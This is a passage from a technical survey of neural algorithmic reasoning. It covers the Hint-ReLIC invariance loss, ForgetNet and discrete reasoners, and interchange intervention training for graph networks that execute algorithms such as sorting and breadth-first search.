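The approach comes from work on images. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, assume that an image comes from its content, such as the shape of an animal, and its style, such as the background or the lighting, and that only content affects the tasks of interest. Nobody can intervene on the style of a photograph directly, so their method, ReLIC, uses augmentations, which are altered copies of the training data. Rotating, cropping or greying an image stands in for an intervention on its style. Mitrovic and colleagues note that the choice of augmentations implicitly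 defines what counts as style. The same holds for Hint-ReLIC, but there one can often check the choice by reasoning about the algorithm, which is not possible for photographs. (The letters can confuse: ReLIC uses $C$ for content, the part that matters, and Hint-ReLIC uses a superscript $c$ for the part that does not.)

### The contrastive loss and the KL penalty

Suppose $x$ is a snapshot and $x'$ is an augmented copy with the same next step. Let $f(x,i)$ be the network's representation of the hint at index $i$, and let $\phi$ measure how similar two representations are. With one augmented copy per input, which is what Bevilacqua and colleagues use, the loss at step $t$ is

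$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f(x,i),\, f(x',i)\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp \phi\big(f(x,i),\, f(x',j)\big)} \;+\; \alpha \sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{x\to x'},\; p_{x'\to x}\big)$$

The first term is contrastive and works like the loss that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used for sorting. It pulls together matching hints in the original and the copy and pushes different ones apart. Training also applies the term with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged. The similarity $\phi$ is the dot product of the two representations after a small two-layer network has transformed them, divided by a temperature of 0.1.

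When a depth-first search enters node 4 from node 2, node 2 becomes the parent of node 4. The network chooses this parent by computing a representation for each candidate pair, such as (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 3). The loss makes the representation of (4, 2) in the original graph similar to that of (4, 2) in the augmented graph, and dissimilar to those of all other pairs $(4, u)$ there, including pairs with the newly added nodes.

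The second term compares two probability distributions. The first comes from turning the similarities between hint $i$ in the original and every hint in the copy into probabilities:

$$p_{x\to x'}(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp \phi\big(f(x,i), f(x',j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp \phi\big(f(x,i), f(x',k)\big)}$$

The other distribution, $p_{x'\to x}$, compares hint $i$ in the copy with the hints of the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_j p(j)\log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$ is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. To keep the penalty low, the network must therefore match hints correctly and also spread probability over the incorrect matches in the same way in both directions. Bevilacqua and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\alpha$ to 1.

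On its own, the KL penalty can be reduced to zero by a useless network that gives every hint the same representation, because both distributions are then uniform. The contrastive term prevents this by requiring different hints to have different representations. A later version of ReLIC for images, presented in *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022), also blocks the gradient through part of the KL term to avoid degenerate solutions.

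Bevilacqua and colleagues write that the new loss replaces the loss for predicting the next hint, but they also describe it as an addition to the baseline, so its relation to the old hint loss is not entirely clear. This matters because the new loss alone does not train the network to predict the correct hint. In bubble sort, the rules "swap if the left number is larger" and "never swap" are both invariant to everything except the two numbers being compared, so something else in the training has to favour the correct rule.

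### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

The contrastive term trains the network to tell individual hints apart, whereas the aim is to predict the algorithm's next step. Theorem 4.1 connects these two tasks through refinements. A task $R$ refines a task $T$ if any two inputs with the same answer under $R$ also have the same answer under $T$. For example, naming an animal's breed refines the task of telling cats from dogs, since the breed determines the species. The contrastive term's task puts every instance in its own class, which is the finest possible refinement.

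Let $Y^R$ be a refinement of the next hint $Y$, and write $P_x$ for probabilities under the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X_t^c=x)$. The theorem states that if $P_x(Y^R\mid f) = P_{x'}(Y^R\mid f)$ for all $x$ and $x'$, then $P_x(Y\mid f) = P_{x'}(Y\mid f)$ as well. The proof has four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
P_x(Y\mid f) &= \sum_{r} P_x(Y\mid Y^R=r)\,P_x(Y^R=r\mid f)\\
&= \sum_{r} P(Y\mid Y^R=r)\,P_x(Y^R=r\mid f)\\
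&= \sum_{r} P(Y\mid Y^R=r)\,P_{x'}(Y^R=r\mid f)\\
&= P_{x'}(Y\mid f)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the probability by the value of the refinement $Y^R$ and drops $f$ from the first factor because $Y^R$ already determines $Y$. The second line uses the assumption that the irrelevant part of the snapshot does not affect how $Y^R$ determines $Y$. The third line applies the theorem's premise, and the last reverses the first two steps.

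The proof is sound, but it relies on the strong premise that the network is exactly invariant to every possible value of the irrelevant part, which includes inputs of any size. Training only encourages invariance on the augmented copies the network sees, and those have at most one node more than the largest training input. Bevilacqua and colleagues write that they can "provably ensure" that irrelevant changes do not affect the predicted step. This is true of a network that satisfies the premise, but nobody has shown that a trained network does so on a graph of 64 nodes.

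The theorem also does not guarantee that the network's predictions are correct. A network that represents every input identically makes invariant predictions of the next step, but it cannot predict that step well.

### Augmentations that stand in for interventions

Someone has to supply the harmless changes, and Bevilacqua and colleagues do so for each family of algorithms.

| Algorithms | Change to the input | Same steps as the original? |
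|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd–Warshall, Kruskal, Prim | Add a subgraph with no edge to the original graph | Yes, according to Bevilacqua and colleagues |
| Articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, topological sort (all based on depth-first search) | Add later-numbered nodes and connect them to the node that the search is about to enter | Yes, up to that step |
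| Insertion sort | Append items to the end of the list | Yes, for the length of the original run |
| Bubble sort, quicksort, heapsort | Append items to the end of the list | Not always |
| Binary search, minimum | Append random numbers other than the one sought | Not always |

For depth-first search, the change works because the search cannot reach the new nodes before it enters the node they are attached to. In the earlier example, the new nodes connect only to node 4, so every step up to "2 becomes the parent of 4" stays the same. After that step, the search may explore the new nodes, and training no longer applies the contrastive loss.

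In the network that Bevilacqua and colleagues use, every node exchanges messages with every other node, and the edges of the input graph are only features of those connections. The nodes of an added subgraph can therefore disturb the original nodes even when no edge of the input graph connects the two groups, and the network has to learn to ignore the added nodes.

The claim that these changes leave the steps intact looks too strong for Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the tree with the lowest total weight that connects a graph by going through all the edges from lightest to heaviest. Unless the new edges are all heavier than the original ones, the algorithm processes some new edges before original ones, which delays the steps on those original edges.

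Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that, among the sorting algorithms, only insertion sort's earlier steps are unchanged by appending items, because it does not reach the last items until it has dealt with the earlier ones. On [2, 1, 3], bubble sort compares 2 with 1, then 2 with 3, and then starts a new pass by comparing 1 with 2. If we append a 0, the third step compares 3 with 0 instead. Hint-ReLIC still uses the steps of the short list as the target for the long one, so at the third step it trains the network to ignore the 0, which bubble sort would be moving. Binary search has a similar problem because it starts in the middle of the list, and appending items changes where the middle is.

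Bevilacqua and colleagues accept such mismatches to keep the method simple. They regard the loss as training the network to ignore elements not involved in the current step. This may be a good way to train a network to sort long lists, but it weakens the case that the network runs bubble sort or quicksort in particular.

To save computation, the method picks one random step per input, builds one copy for it and reuses that copy at all earlier steps. It never runs the algorithm on the copies. Bevilacqua and colleagues mention a more general alternative, which is to change the input at random, run the algorithm and keep only the changes that do not affect the next step. This would require no prior knowledge of which changes are irrelevant to each step, but it would take much more computation.

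### Results and ablations

The baseline is Triplet-GMPNN trained on hints in the usual way. The table gives scores on inputs of the larger test size, averaged over three training runs. The bottom row is the plain average over all 17 algorithms on which Bevilacqua and colleagues ran the full method.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Baseline, reversed pointers | No hints | Hint-ReLIC, no reversed pointers | Hint-ReLIC |
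|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.12 | 49.13 | 68.50 | 77.15 | 95.16 |
| Insertion sort | 75.28 | 87.21 | 77.29 | 67.80 | 92.70 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.51 | 46.28 | 40.80 | 57.38 | 72.23 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.53 | 31.40 | 57.63 | 81.42 | 76.79 |
| Binary search | 74.60 | 50.42 | 93.21 | 86.65 | 89.68 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.64 | 99.93 | 99.89 | 98.23 | 99.00 |
| Average of 17 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

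Hint-ReLIC beat the baseline on 15 of the 17 algorithms, and also beat the network without hints on 15. The largest gain was on heapsort, where the score almost tripled. On binary search, the network without hints scored about 3.5 points higher than Hint-ReLIC. This might be because the augmentation fits binary search poorly, though heapsort's augmentation is also inexact and did no visible harm.

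Part of the improvement comes from reversed pointers, which Bevilacqua and colleagues added alongside the invariance loss. Whenever a hint makes node A point to node B, a further hint records the pointer from B back to A. For depth-first search, this change alone raised the baseline from 39.71% to 100%, the perfect score mentioned earlier, so they did not apply the invariance loss to that algorithm.

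On the other 17 algorithms, the two changes together raise the average by more than the sum of their separate gains. Reversed pointers alone add about 1.5 points and the invariance loss alone about 6.4, but together they add 14. The most striking case is insertion sort, where removing reversed pointers lowers Hint-ReLIC from 92.70% to 67.80%. That is below the ordinary baseline, even though insertion sort is the only sorting algorithm with an exact augmentation. With only three runs and a standard error of nearly 11 points, the drop below the baseline could be chance. The fall from 92.70% is less likely to be noise, and it suggests that the invariance loss needs well-chosen hints.

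The KL penalty adds little on average, raising the score from 92.3% with the contrastive term alone to 93.0% with both. Heapsort gains almost six points from the penalty, while insertion sort loses more than two. The penalty is there to satisfy the premise of Theorem 4.1, and Mitrovic and colleagues had likewise argued that the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee generalisation. Since the network did nearly as well on average without the penalty, the theorem probably does not explain most of the method's gain on these tasks.

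Newer architectures have since beaten these scores. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report more than 95% on both sorting and Floyd–Warshall, compared with Hint-ReLIC's 72.23% on Floyd–Warshall. They also found that removing hints improved results on most tasks. Hint-ReLIC showed that training with hints can work better than training without them in the network of its time, but its results do not show that a stronger network needs hints.

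All these figures measure final answers. Bevilacqua and colleagues say that their representations help networks execute algorithms more faithfully, but they do not report how accurately the trained networks reproduce the hints. They also do not check how early the answer can be read from the hidden state, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos did for the CLRS baseline.

### What "causal" means in this method

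In Hint-ReLIC, "causal" describes the algorithm. The graph shows how the algorithm's data produce its next step, and the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X_t^c=x)$ changes the irrelevant part of that data mid-run. In practice, training uses an altered input instead of this intervention. The network processes the original and altered inputs from start to finish, and the loss compares the resulting hidden states. Unlike an interchange intervention, this procedure does not overwrite any hidden state.

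Every hidden state in the comparison therefore comes from an ordinary run, where nothing has made the network's record of its progress disagree with the input it receives. The earlier network, with one half for the hints and one for the answer, could satisfy the invariance loss in the first half and still sort directly in the second.

Unlike step supervision, training for invariance rules out solutions whose hint representations depend on elements the algorithm ignores, even if those solutions predict every training hint correctly. If the input changes are truly irrelevant to the algorithm, a network that responds to them must be departing from it, and one can detect this without knowing where the network stores information.

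This invariance is much less useful for telling algorithms apart. The same disconnected subgraph is used for seven algorithms in the table, including Dijkstra and Bellman–Ford, which both find shortest paths. A network that ignores the subgraph could be running either of them, or another method that works only on the part of the graph reachable from the start node. If Hint-ReLIC favours one algorithm over another, it does so through the hints whose representations it compares, not through the invariance.

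### Later work on trained invariance

Hint-ReLIC uses the hints of one algorithm to determine which elements matter at each step. The contrastive loss of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova needs no hints. For spanning trees, they kept the graph and changed the edge weights while preserving their order. The loss gave a large gain on sorting but not on the other tasks. Scores went from 92.89% to 93.15% on Kruskal's algorithm, from 85.70% to 85.20% on Prim's and from 85.29% to 87.12% on binary search, all within the spread between runs. They had no useful version for shortest paths. Rescaling all the edge lengths leaves the algorithm's steps unchanged, but the network's normalisation layers already cancel most of the effect.

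*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) examines most directly what invariance training does to a network. Dong and Qin point out that a network which ignores everything added to its input would pass any test made only of additions that leave the answer unchanged. To find out whether training produces such networks, they also need additions that change the answer. They use minimum spanning trees, for which they can prove the effect of each change.

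A triangle whose edges AB, BC and AC have weights 1, 2 and 3 can illustrate all three changes. Its minimum spanning tree consists of AB and BC.

- Attach new nodes through a single edge. No cycle can pass through that edge, so AB and BC stay in the tree whatever the weights.
- Attach new nodes D and E through two edges, AD of weight 0.4 and CE of weight 0.6, with DE of weight 0.5 between them. This closes a cycle through A, D, E, C and B, whose heaviest edge is BC, so BC leaves the tree.
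- Attach nothing and lower AC from 3 to 1.5. Now AC enters the tree and BC leaves it.

A network that has learned to ignore attachments gets the first change right, wrongly keeps BC after the second, and can still get the third right.

Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer, in which all nodes attend to one another, on graphs of 16 nodes. After ordinary training, its answers were far from invariant. They took 64-node graphs that the network had solved perfectly and attached another 64 nodes through a single edge. This changed at least one of the original answers in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the training run. Omitting the connecting edge barely reduced these rates. Networks evidently have the weakness that Hint-ReLIC is meant to correct.

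They then trained new copies with several kinds of invariance objective, using attachments joined to the graph by a single edge. One objective has the same form as Hint-ReLIC's loss but differs from the method in two ways. It compares representations of the final answer, because this network has no intermediate steps, and its added nodes are connected to the graph. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, for 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments. "Weight" is the strength of the invariance penalty.

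| Training | Changed an answer that should stay fixed | Reacted to a two-edge attachment | Reacted to a changed weight inside the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Added examples only, no penalty | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Added examples and KL penalty, weight 10 | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Hint-ReLIC's form of loss, weight 1 | 2.02 | 79.0 | 99.5 |
| Hint-ReLIC's form of loss, weight 10 | 0.91 | 69.4 | 99.5 |

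Every objective made the network more stable under harmless attachments but less responsive to attachments that matter. Accuracy on unaltered graphs changed by at most half a percentage point, so it did not reveal this loss of responsiveness. The changed-weight test did not reveal it either, because that test involves no attachments.

Dong and Qin's explanation is that every attachment in training was harmless, so the network could reduce the loss by responding less to attachments in general. They did not look inside the network to confirm this. The two-edge attachments also differ from the harmless ones in other ways, such as having lighter connecting edges, and all the graphs come from one generator. The results show that whether invariance training appears to work depends on the test, but they do not isolate the reason.

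The same could happen with Hint-ReLIC, whose graph augmentations are all designed to be harmless, but nobody has run this test on it. The other evidence is mixed. Bevilacqua and colleagues found large gains from Hint-ReLIC on bigger inputs, whereas in Dong and Qin's experiments invariance training lowered accuracy on 64-node graphs from about 0.96 to between 0.76 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. These results do not contradict each other, because Hint-ReLIC's networks used hints and reversed pointers and Dong and Qin's used neither.

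### Invariance by construction

The trade-off is avoidable. Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained network, with its weights unchanged, separately on each block of the graph. A block is a piece that stays connected if any one node is removed. Whether an edge belongs to the minimum spanning tree depends only on its own block, and a harmless attachment adds blocks without altering the old ones. The network then changed none of the fixed answers and still reacted to 98.1% of the two-edge attachments. The same procedure restored only part of the responsiveness that the networks with invariance training had lost, so most of the damage was in their weights.

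Mohsenvand builds a different invariance into the layer. For 12 of the CLRS tasks, the answer depends only on how the input numbers compare with each other. The strict version of the network for these tasks uses the numbers only in comparisons made inside the layer, so replacing them with any others in the same order cannot change its answer, whatever the weights are. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova encouraged this invariance with a loss, but here it holds exactly and on inputs of every size. The network got every test input right on nine of the 12 tasks.

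Both constructions provide what Theorem 4.1 has to assume, but they require knowing in advance what the answer depends on. Neither makes the network follow a particular algorithm, since every comparison sort is invariant to order-preserving changes, and any correct method for spanning trees gives the same result block by block.

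## Restricting the network to the algorithm's own state

A network can predict every hint without using those predictions, because its hidden state carries other information from one step to the next. Hint losses and invariance penalties both allow this. A more direct remedy is to prevent the network from passing that other information between steps.

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, argue that an algorithm has no need for the channel. A process has the Markov property if its present state determines its next state, whatever happened earlier. An algorithm has this property as long as the record of its state is complete, and Bohde and colleagues hold that the CLRS hints are complete in this sense. They therefore drop the old hidden state from the network's update. In the earlier notation,

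$$h^{(t)} = P\big(h^{(t-1)},\, x,\, \hat{y}^{(t-1)}\big) \quad\text{becomes}\quad h^{(t)} = P\big(x,\, \hat{y}^{(t-1)}\big)$$

The network still has recall, so it sees the input $x$ at every step, but its predicted hints are now its only memory.

### How the bottleneck gives hints causal force

Let $F(x, \hat{y}) = D_{\text{hint}}(P(x, \hat{y}))$ be one complete step of this network, so that $\hat{y}^{(t+1)} = F(x, \hat{y}^{(t)})$. If we replace $\hat{y}^{(t)}$ with another value $v$, everything that follows depends only on $x$ and $v$. A network with a free hidden state could instead continue the original run in that state, unaffected by the replacement.

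Let $A(x, v)$ be the algorithm's rule for the next state. If $F(x, v) = A(x, v)$ for every input $x$ and state $v$, the network matches the algorithm at each step after the replacement. Interchange interventions on the state then always succeed, provided the output decoder is also correct.

Step supervision trains $F$ directly, but only on pairs in which $v$ is the state that the algorithm reaches on $x$. In insertion sort, the network can therefore still ignore $v$ at the last step and sort $x$ from scratch. Interchange interventions also create pairs in which $v$ is a different state.

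Breadth-first search leaves much less room for such a shortcut if messages travel only along the graph's edges. When the search should reach a node five edges from the start node cannot be determined from that node's input, so the node has to wait for a neighbour's bit. If the network combines messages by taking their maximum, three yes-or-no facts describe a node's situation: whether it is the start node, whether the search has reached it, and whether the search has reached any of its neighbours. Five of the eight combinations occur in ordinary runs on undirected graphs. The other three are an unreached start node with a reached neighbour, an unreached start node without one, and a reached node other than the start node with no reached neighbour.

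Swapping in the bits from a run with a different start node can produce these missing cases. The algorithm would keep the swapped-in bits and spread outward from them. A network could instead turn the base input's start node back on, because the input still marks it, and doing so would not have increased its training loss. So the bottleneck forces the network to use its predicted state wherever the input alone is not enough, but it does not guarantee that the network responds correctly to every state.

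### Errors that build up in the hidden state

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) show in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* that the hidden state can cause failures even in networks that fit the hints perfectly. They trained networks to run breadth-first search on graphs of at most 16 nodes, nearly all of them at most five edges deep. At each step, the network received its own predicted bits and the start-node marker, along with each node's degree (its number of neighbours), which the algorithm does not need.

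Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then tested the networks on long chains of dense clusters. Six of the 23 trained networks failed, although they reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. After some correct steps, they marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. To locate the cause, the researchers reset the hidden state to zero every four steps without changing the weights or the predicted bits. This repaired five of the six networks. The sixth failed by step five, so the resets had little chance to help it.

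A version that carried no hidden state between steps solved the deep graphs in all 23 runs, but on random graphs of 800 nodes it found the right parent for only 69% of nodes on average. The networks that kept their hidden state but did not receive the degree found every parent. Removing the hidden state stops errors from building up in it, but the network can still respond to irrelevant information in the input at each step.

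### ForgetNet and its gated version

Bohde and colleagues call their history-free network ForgetNet. They compared it with an otherwise identical network that keeps its hidden state, using ten training runs per algorithm and the usual 64-node CLRS tests. ForgetNet did better on 23 of the 30 algorithms. The table gives some of the scores for both networks and for a gated version, G-ForgetNet.

| Algorithm | With hidden state | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
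|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.33 | 97.12 | 74.31 |
| Insertion sort | 70.62 | 95.19 | 98.40 |
| Bubble sort | 61.93 | 75.12 | 83.19 |
| Naive string matching | 80.32 | 62.22 | 97.02 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.00 | 38.14 | 56.32 |
| Average of 30 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 82.9 |

ForgetNet may do worse than the baseline on string matching and Floyd–Warshall because Bohde and colleagues train it without teacher forcing. The network has to learn the second step from its own poor first prediction, and the errors grow with every further step. A hidden state lets a network work around bad predictions and gives the training signal a more direct path back through many steps. On Floyd–Warshall, ForgetNet's training loss stayed higher than the baseline's, with the widest gap at the later steps.

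G-ForgetNet brings the hidden state back during training and then discourages its use. A gate $g_i^{(t)}$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies the old hidden state before it enters the next step:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \big[\bar{x}_i^{(t)},\; g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\big] \qquad g_i^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{MLP}\big([\bar{x}_i^{(t)},\, h_i^{(t-1)}]\big)\Big)$$

Here $\bar{x}_i^{(t)}$ encodes the input and the current hints at node $i$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, MLP is a small network and $\sigma$ maps its output to between 0 and 1. The loss at each step is the hint loss plus the penalty $\lambda \sum_i \lVert g_i^{(t)} \rVert$, and this penalty is small when the gates are nearly closed. Bohde and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each algorithm so that the penalty would make up about half the total loss after 6,000 of the 10,000 training updates.

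G-ForgetNet beat the baseline on all 30 algorithms and beat ForgetNet on 26 of them. Without the penalty that pushes its gates shut, G-ForgetNet averaged 79.31%, so most of its advantage over ForgetNet depends on that penalty. Its one large loss to ForgetNet was on depth-first search, where it scored almost 23 points lower.

On Floyd–Warshall, the part of the hidden state that passed the gate shrank almost to zero during training, and most other algorithms showed a similar trend. This suggests that the trained network hardly uses its history on ordinary inputs. However, the gate's opening still depends on the hidden state and the current hints, so an intervention that creates an unusual combination of the two could open it again.

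Even ForgetNet's bottleneck may let through more information than intended. The training pipeline it builds on uses soft hints, which are probabilities instead of definite values. The difference between 0.93 and 0.97 can carry information unrelated to the bit the hint is supposed to represent.

Mahdavi and colleagues had earlier tried to exploit the Markov property, mostly on depth-first search. They hoped to train each step separately, which would be easier and need less memory, but found no gain over networks that kept their history. Adding rounded hidden states did not help either. Without scores for these attempts, one can only guess why Bohde and colleagues had their greatest success on the same algorithm. The benefit seems to depend on the set-up, because when Bohde and colleagues trained one ForgetNet on all 30 algorithms together, it scored 38.51% on depth-first search, barely above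 the baseline's 36.35%.

### Discrete states and separate numbers

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, make the bottleneck much stricter. Between steps, each node and each edge holds one state from a finite set that stays the same however large the graph is. For breadth-first search, two node states and two edge states are enough. They can record whether the search has reached a node and whether an edge points to a node's parent.

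Many algorithms also need numbers, such as edge lengths or node indices, which a finite set of states cannot represent. The network keeps these numbers, called scalars, in a separate store.

1. Each node scores its incoming edges by attention, a learned measure of relevance that here depends on the discrete states of the edge and its two ends.
2. A flag marks the edge with the best scalar, meaning the smallest or the largest depending on the task, and the flag can raise that edge's score.
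3. The node takes the message from the highest-scoring edge and ignores all the others.
4. A small network computes a new vector from the node's old state and this message, and a final layer converts the vector into one of the allowed states. Edges update in a similar way.
5. The new states determine what happens to the scalars.

In simplified notation, with $b_{ij}$ for the flag, $a$ for the score and $V$ for the message, the node update is

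$$j^* = \arg\max_{j}\; a\big(x_i^t, x_j^t, e_{ij}^t, b_{ij}\big) \qquad x_i^{t+1} = \mathrm{Discretize}\Big(U\big(x_i^t,\, V(x_{j^*}^t)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the search has just reached nodes 3 and 5, the two neighbours of node 7. Their states are identical, so the flag on the lower index breaks the tie, and node 7 takes node 3 as its parent. Choosing a single message avoids the averaging of ordinary attention, whose weights spread more thinly as the number of neighbours grows.

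The network never computes new numbers freely. It only decides whether to keep a scalar, add one to it, or pass it between a node and an edge:

$$s_i^{t+1} = \mathrm{inc}(x_i^t) + \mathrm{keep}(x_i^t)\, s_i^t + \sum_{j} \mathrm{push}(e_{ji}^t)\, s_{ji}^t$$

Each of the three functions returns 0 or 1, and a matching rule updates the scalars on edges. Dijkstra's algorithm adds distances along a path. If a node at distance 3 passes its scalar to an edge of length 2, the edge holds 5, which it can pass to the node at its other end. The addition is exact, so the network only has to learn when to perform it.

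Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on hints with teacher forcing. Once the network has learned a transition, its discrete prediction is identical to the true hint, so its inputs at test time do not drift slightly from the true values. During training, the choices of state and message start soft and gradually harden, because gradients cannot pass through an abrupt choice. The hints did not specify which neighbour a node should attend to or what to do with the scalars.

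The experiments covered six tasks: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm, finding an independent set (nodes with no edges between them), and eccentricity (the distance from a node to the one farthest from it). The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the test graphs had 16, 80, 160, 800 or 1,600. Averaged over five training runs, the network scored 100% on every task at every size, even when a graph counted as correct only if every node was right. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, a pointer graph network got 98.5% of nodes right but no entire graph right. A single discrete network trained on all six tasks also got perfect scores.

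When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discretisation and kept the rest of the design, performance fell to the level of the baselines or below. They also note that discretising without a separate store for scalars would lose information the algorithms need. This may partly explain why rounding hidden states did not help Mahdavi and colleagues.

### Proving correctness by checking every transition

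The discrete design allows a stronger check than test scores. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and there are finitely many of each, so one can check that the network moves to the right state for every combination. One must also check that the flag raises an edge's score for every pair of states, since the attention rule needs this to break ties correctly. A network that passes these checks will run the algorithm correctly on any graph, because the same transition table applies to graphs of every size.

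Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did these checks by hand on their trained models and report that the models passed. This is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on sampled graphs. The checks cover the transitions and the attention rule but not the decision to stop, because the number of steps came from the true run of the algorithm.

The checks can also establish how the network responds to interventions if they include combinations of states that no ordinary run produces. The right answers for those combinations must come from a target causal model, because the hints from ordinary runs do not contain them. Checking only the combinations that occur in ordinary runs would prove that the answers are right, but it would not cover the missing cases of breadth-first search.

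In this argument, step supervision only helps to find the weights, and the check then shows that they implement the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova say they cannot guarantee that training will reach the correct model from every starting point or with every training distribution, although it did so reliably in their experiments. Each trained network therefore needs its own check.

### The cost of the restriction

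Restricting the network to the algorithm's own state requires knowing that full state before training starts. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* defines the state as the hint values at every node at a given step. For depth-first search, its example includes each node's colour (unseen, open or finished), discovery time and finishing time. The colours alone don't always show where the search is. If an open node has one open neighbour and one unseen neighbour, the search could be at that node or could already have moved on to the open neighbour. A network with a free hidden state can store the current position, but a history-free network needs a hint for it that a single round of message passing can use.

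Training without hints is also hard. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train discrete networks on the answers alone, for breadth-first search only, and never got a perfect validation score. When they examined the best networks, they found that one with $k$ node states tended to use them to label nodes by their distance from the start node, which worked only up to about distance $k$. So limiting a network to finitely many states does not ensure that it learns the intended algorithm. They suggest using as few states as possible, because a network with only two node states cannot store such labels. Mohsenvand's network, which carries only bits and learns without hints, shows that discrete training on answers can succeed, but its bits need not correspond to the variables of a particular algorithm.

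The design also limits what the network can compute. A node that receives one message per step cannot average over its neighbours in that step, so the network cannot reproduce some of the CLRS algorithms one hint at a time. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* reports that the discrete processor did consistently much worse than a standard approximation algorithm on minimum vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. No efficient exact algorithm is known for this problem, so the processor had no short list of correct transitions to learn.

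Discrete reasoners are also less useful for testing interpretability methods because their variables sit in labelled places, which leaves a method little to discover. The same is true of compiled transformers, whose weights come directly from a program. Most networks pass long continuous vectors between layers or steps, and we learn little about how they use those vectors from success with a discrete bottleneck. Making a network follow an algorithm without restricting the form of its hidden state requires training that acts on that state directly.

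## Interchange intervention training

Researchers first used interchange interventions to test finished networks. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses these interventions during training. They swap a value from another run into the network, compute what the algorithm would output after the same swap, and adjust the weights to bring the two outputs closer. The hidden state can remain a long list of continuous numbers, because IIT only constrains how the output responds when part of that state changes.

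### How one update works

Someone first has to write the target causal model as a program and choose an alignment. Each update then has four steps.

1. Draw a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and pick a variable $V$ of the algorithm.
2. Carry out the interchange intervention on $V$ in the algorithm, and keep the output as the label.
3. Carry out the same intervention on $\Pi(V)$ in the network.
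4. Compare the network's output with the label and update the weights.

Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{A}, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For classification, $\mathrm{Loss}$ is usually the cross-entropy. It works on the network's raw scores, so the map $\kappa$ from scores to answers does not appear. If the alignment covers several variables, each one gets its own term. Training normally adds the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs as well.

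The labels are only for outputs, so there is no decoder for $V$. The loss also penalises the earlier networks that store a variable without using it, namely the adding network with the unconnected neuron and the sorting network with two separate halves. If the alignment pairs the variable with the unused part, a swap changes the label but not the network's output.

IIT therefore requires the algorithm to be a program that can continue from a swapped-in value. Step supervision needs only records of ordinary runs, such as the CLRS hints, but these records don't contain the output after a swap, which IIT uses as its label.

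### Why weights below the swap get two gradients

The network's output after a swap depends on the weights through both runs. Write $a_\theta(s)$ for the activations recorded on the source input and $o = g_\theta(b, a)$ for the output on the base input when the aligned part holds $a$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o}\left(\frac{\partial g_\theta(b,a)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial g_\theta(b,a)}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right) \quad\text{at } a = a_\theta(s)$$

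The first term comes from the base run and the second from the source run. Layers above the swap contribute only to the first. Layers below it do two jobs, since they compute the swapped-in value on the source input and everything else in that layer on the base input. When the gradient travels backwards and reaches the swap, it splits and follows both runs, so the same lower weights receive two contributions. (If the swap replaced an entire layer and nothing bypassed it, the lower part of the base run could not affect the output, and its contribution would be zero.)

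The source run's gradient trains the lower layers to store the value of $V$ in the aligned part, in a form that later layers can use. The base run's gradient trains them to keep whatever else the answer needs outside that part, because the swap overwrites anything the base run stored there. The upper layers learn to read the value from the aligned part and use it to compute the answer.

Multi-task training provides only some of this. The gradient from a classifier attached to the aligned part reaches only that part and the layers below it, so it never trains the layers above to use what the classifier can read. Using *pyvene*, a software library for interventions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that what a classifier can read may differ greatly from what a trained language model uses. They looked for the gender of a name in Pythia-6.9B, which had to choose between "he" and "she".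 A linear probe read the gender perfectly from nearly every layer and position they tried, but interventions changed the pronoun at far fewer of them.

### The "and" network, before and after one update

The earlier network for "and", which had 81.25% accuracy on swaps, is small enough to show a complete update. Its weights are $W_1 = [0.45, 0.05]$ and $W_2 = [0.05, 0.5]$, with output weights of 1 and a bias of $-1$, so it outputs true when the score $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is positive. In all six failed swaps, the network outputs false when the algorithm outputs true.

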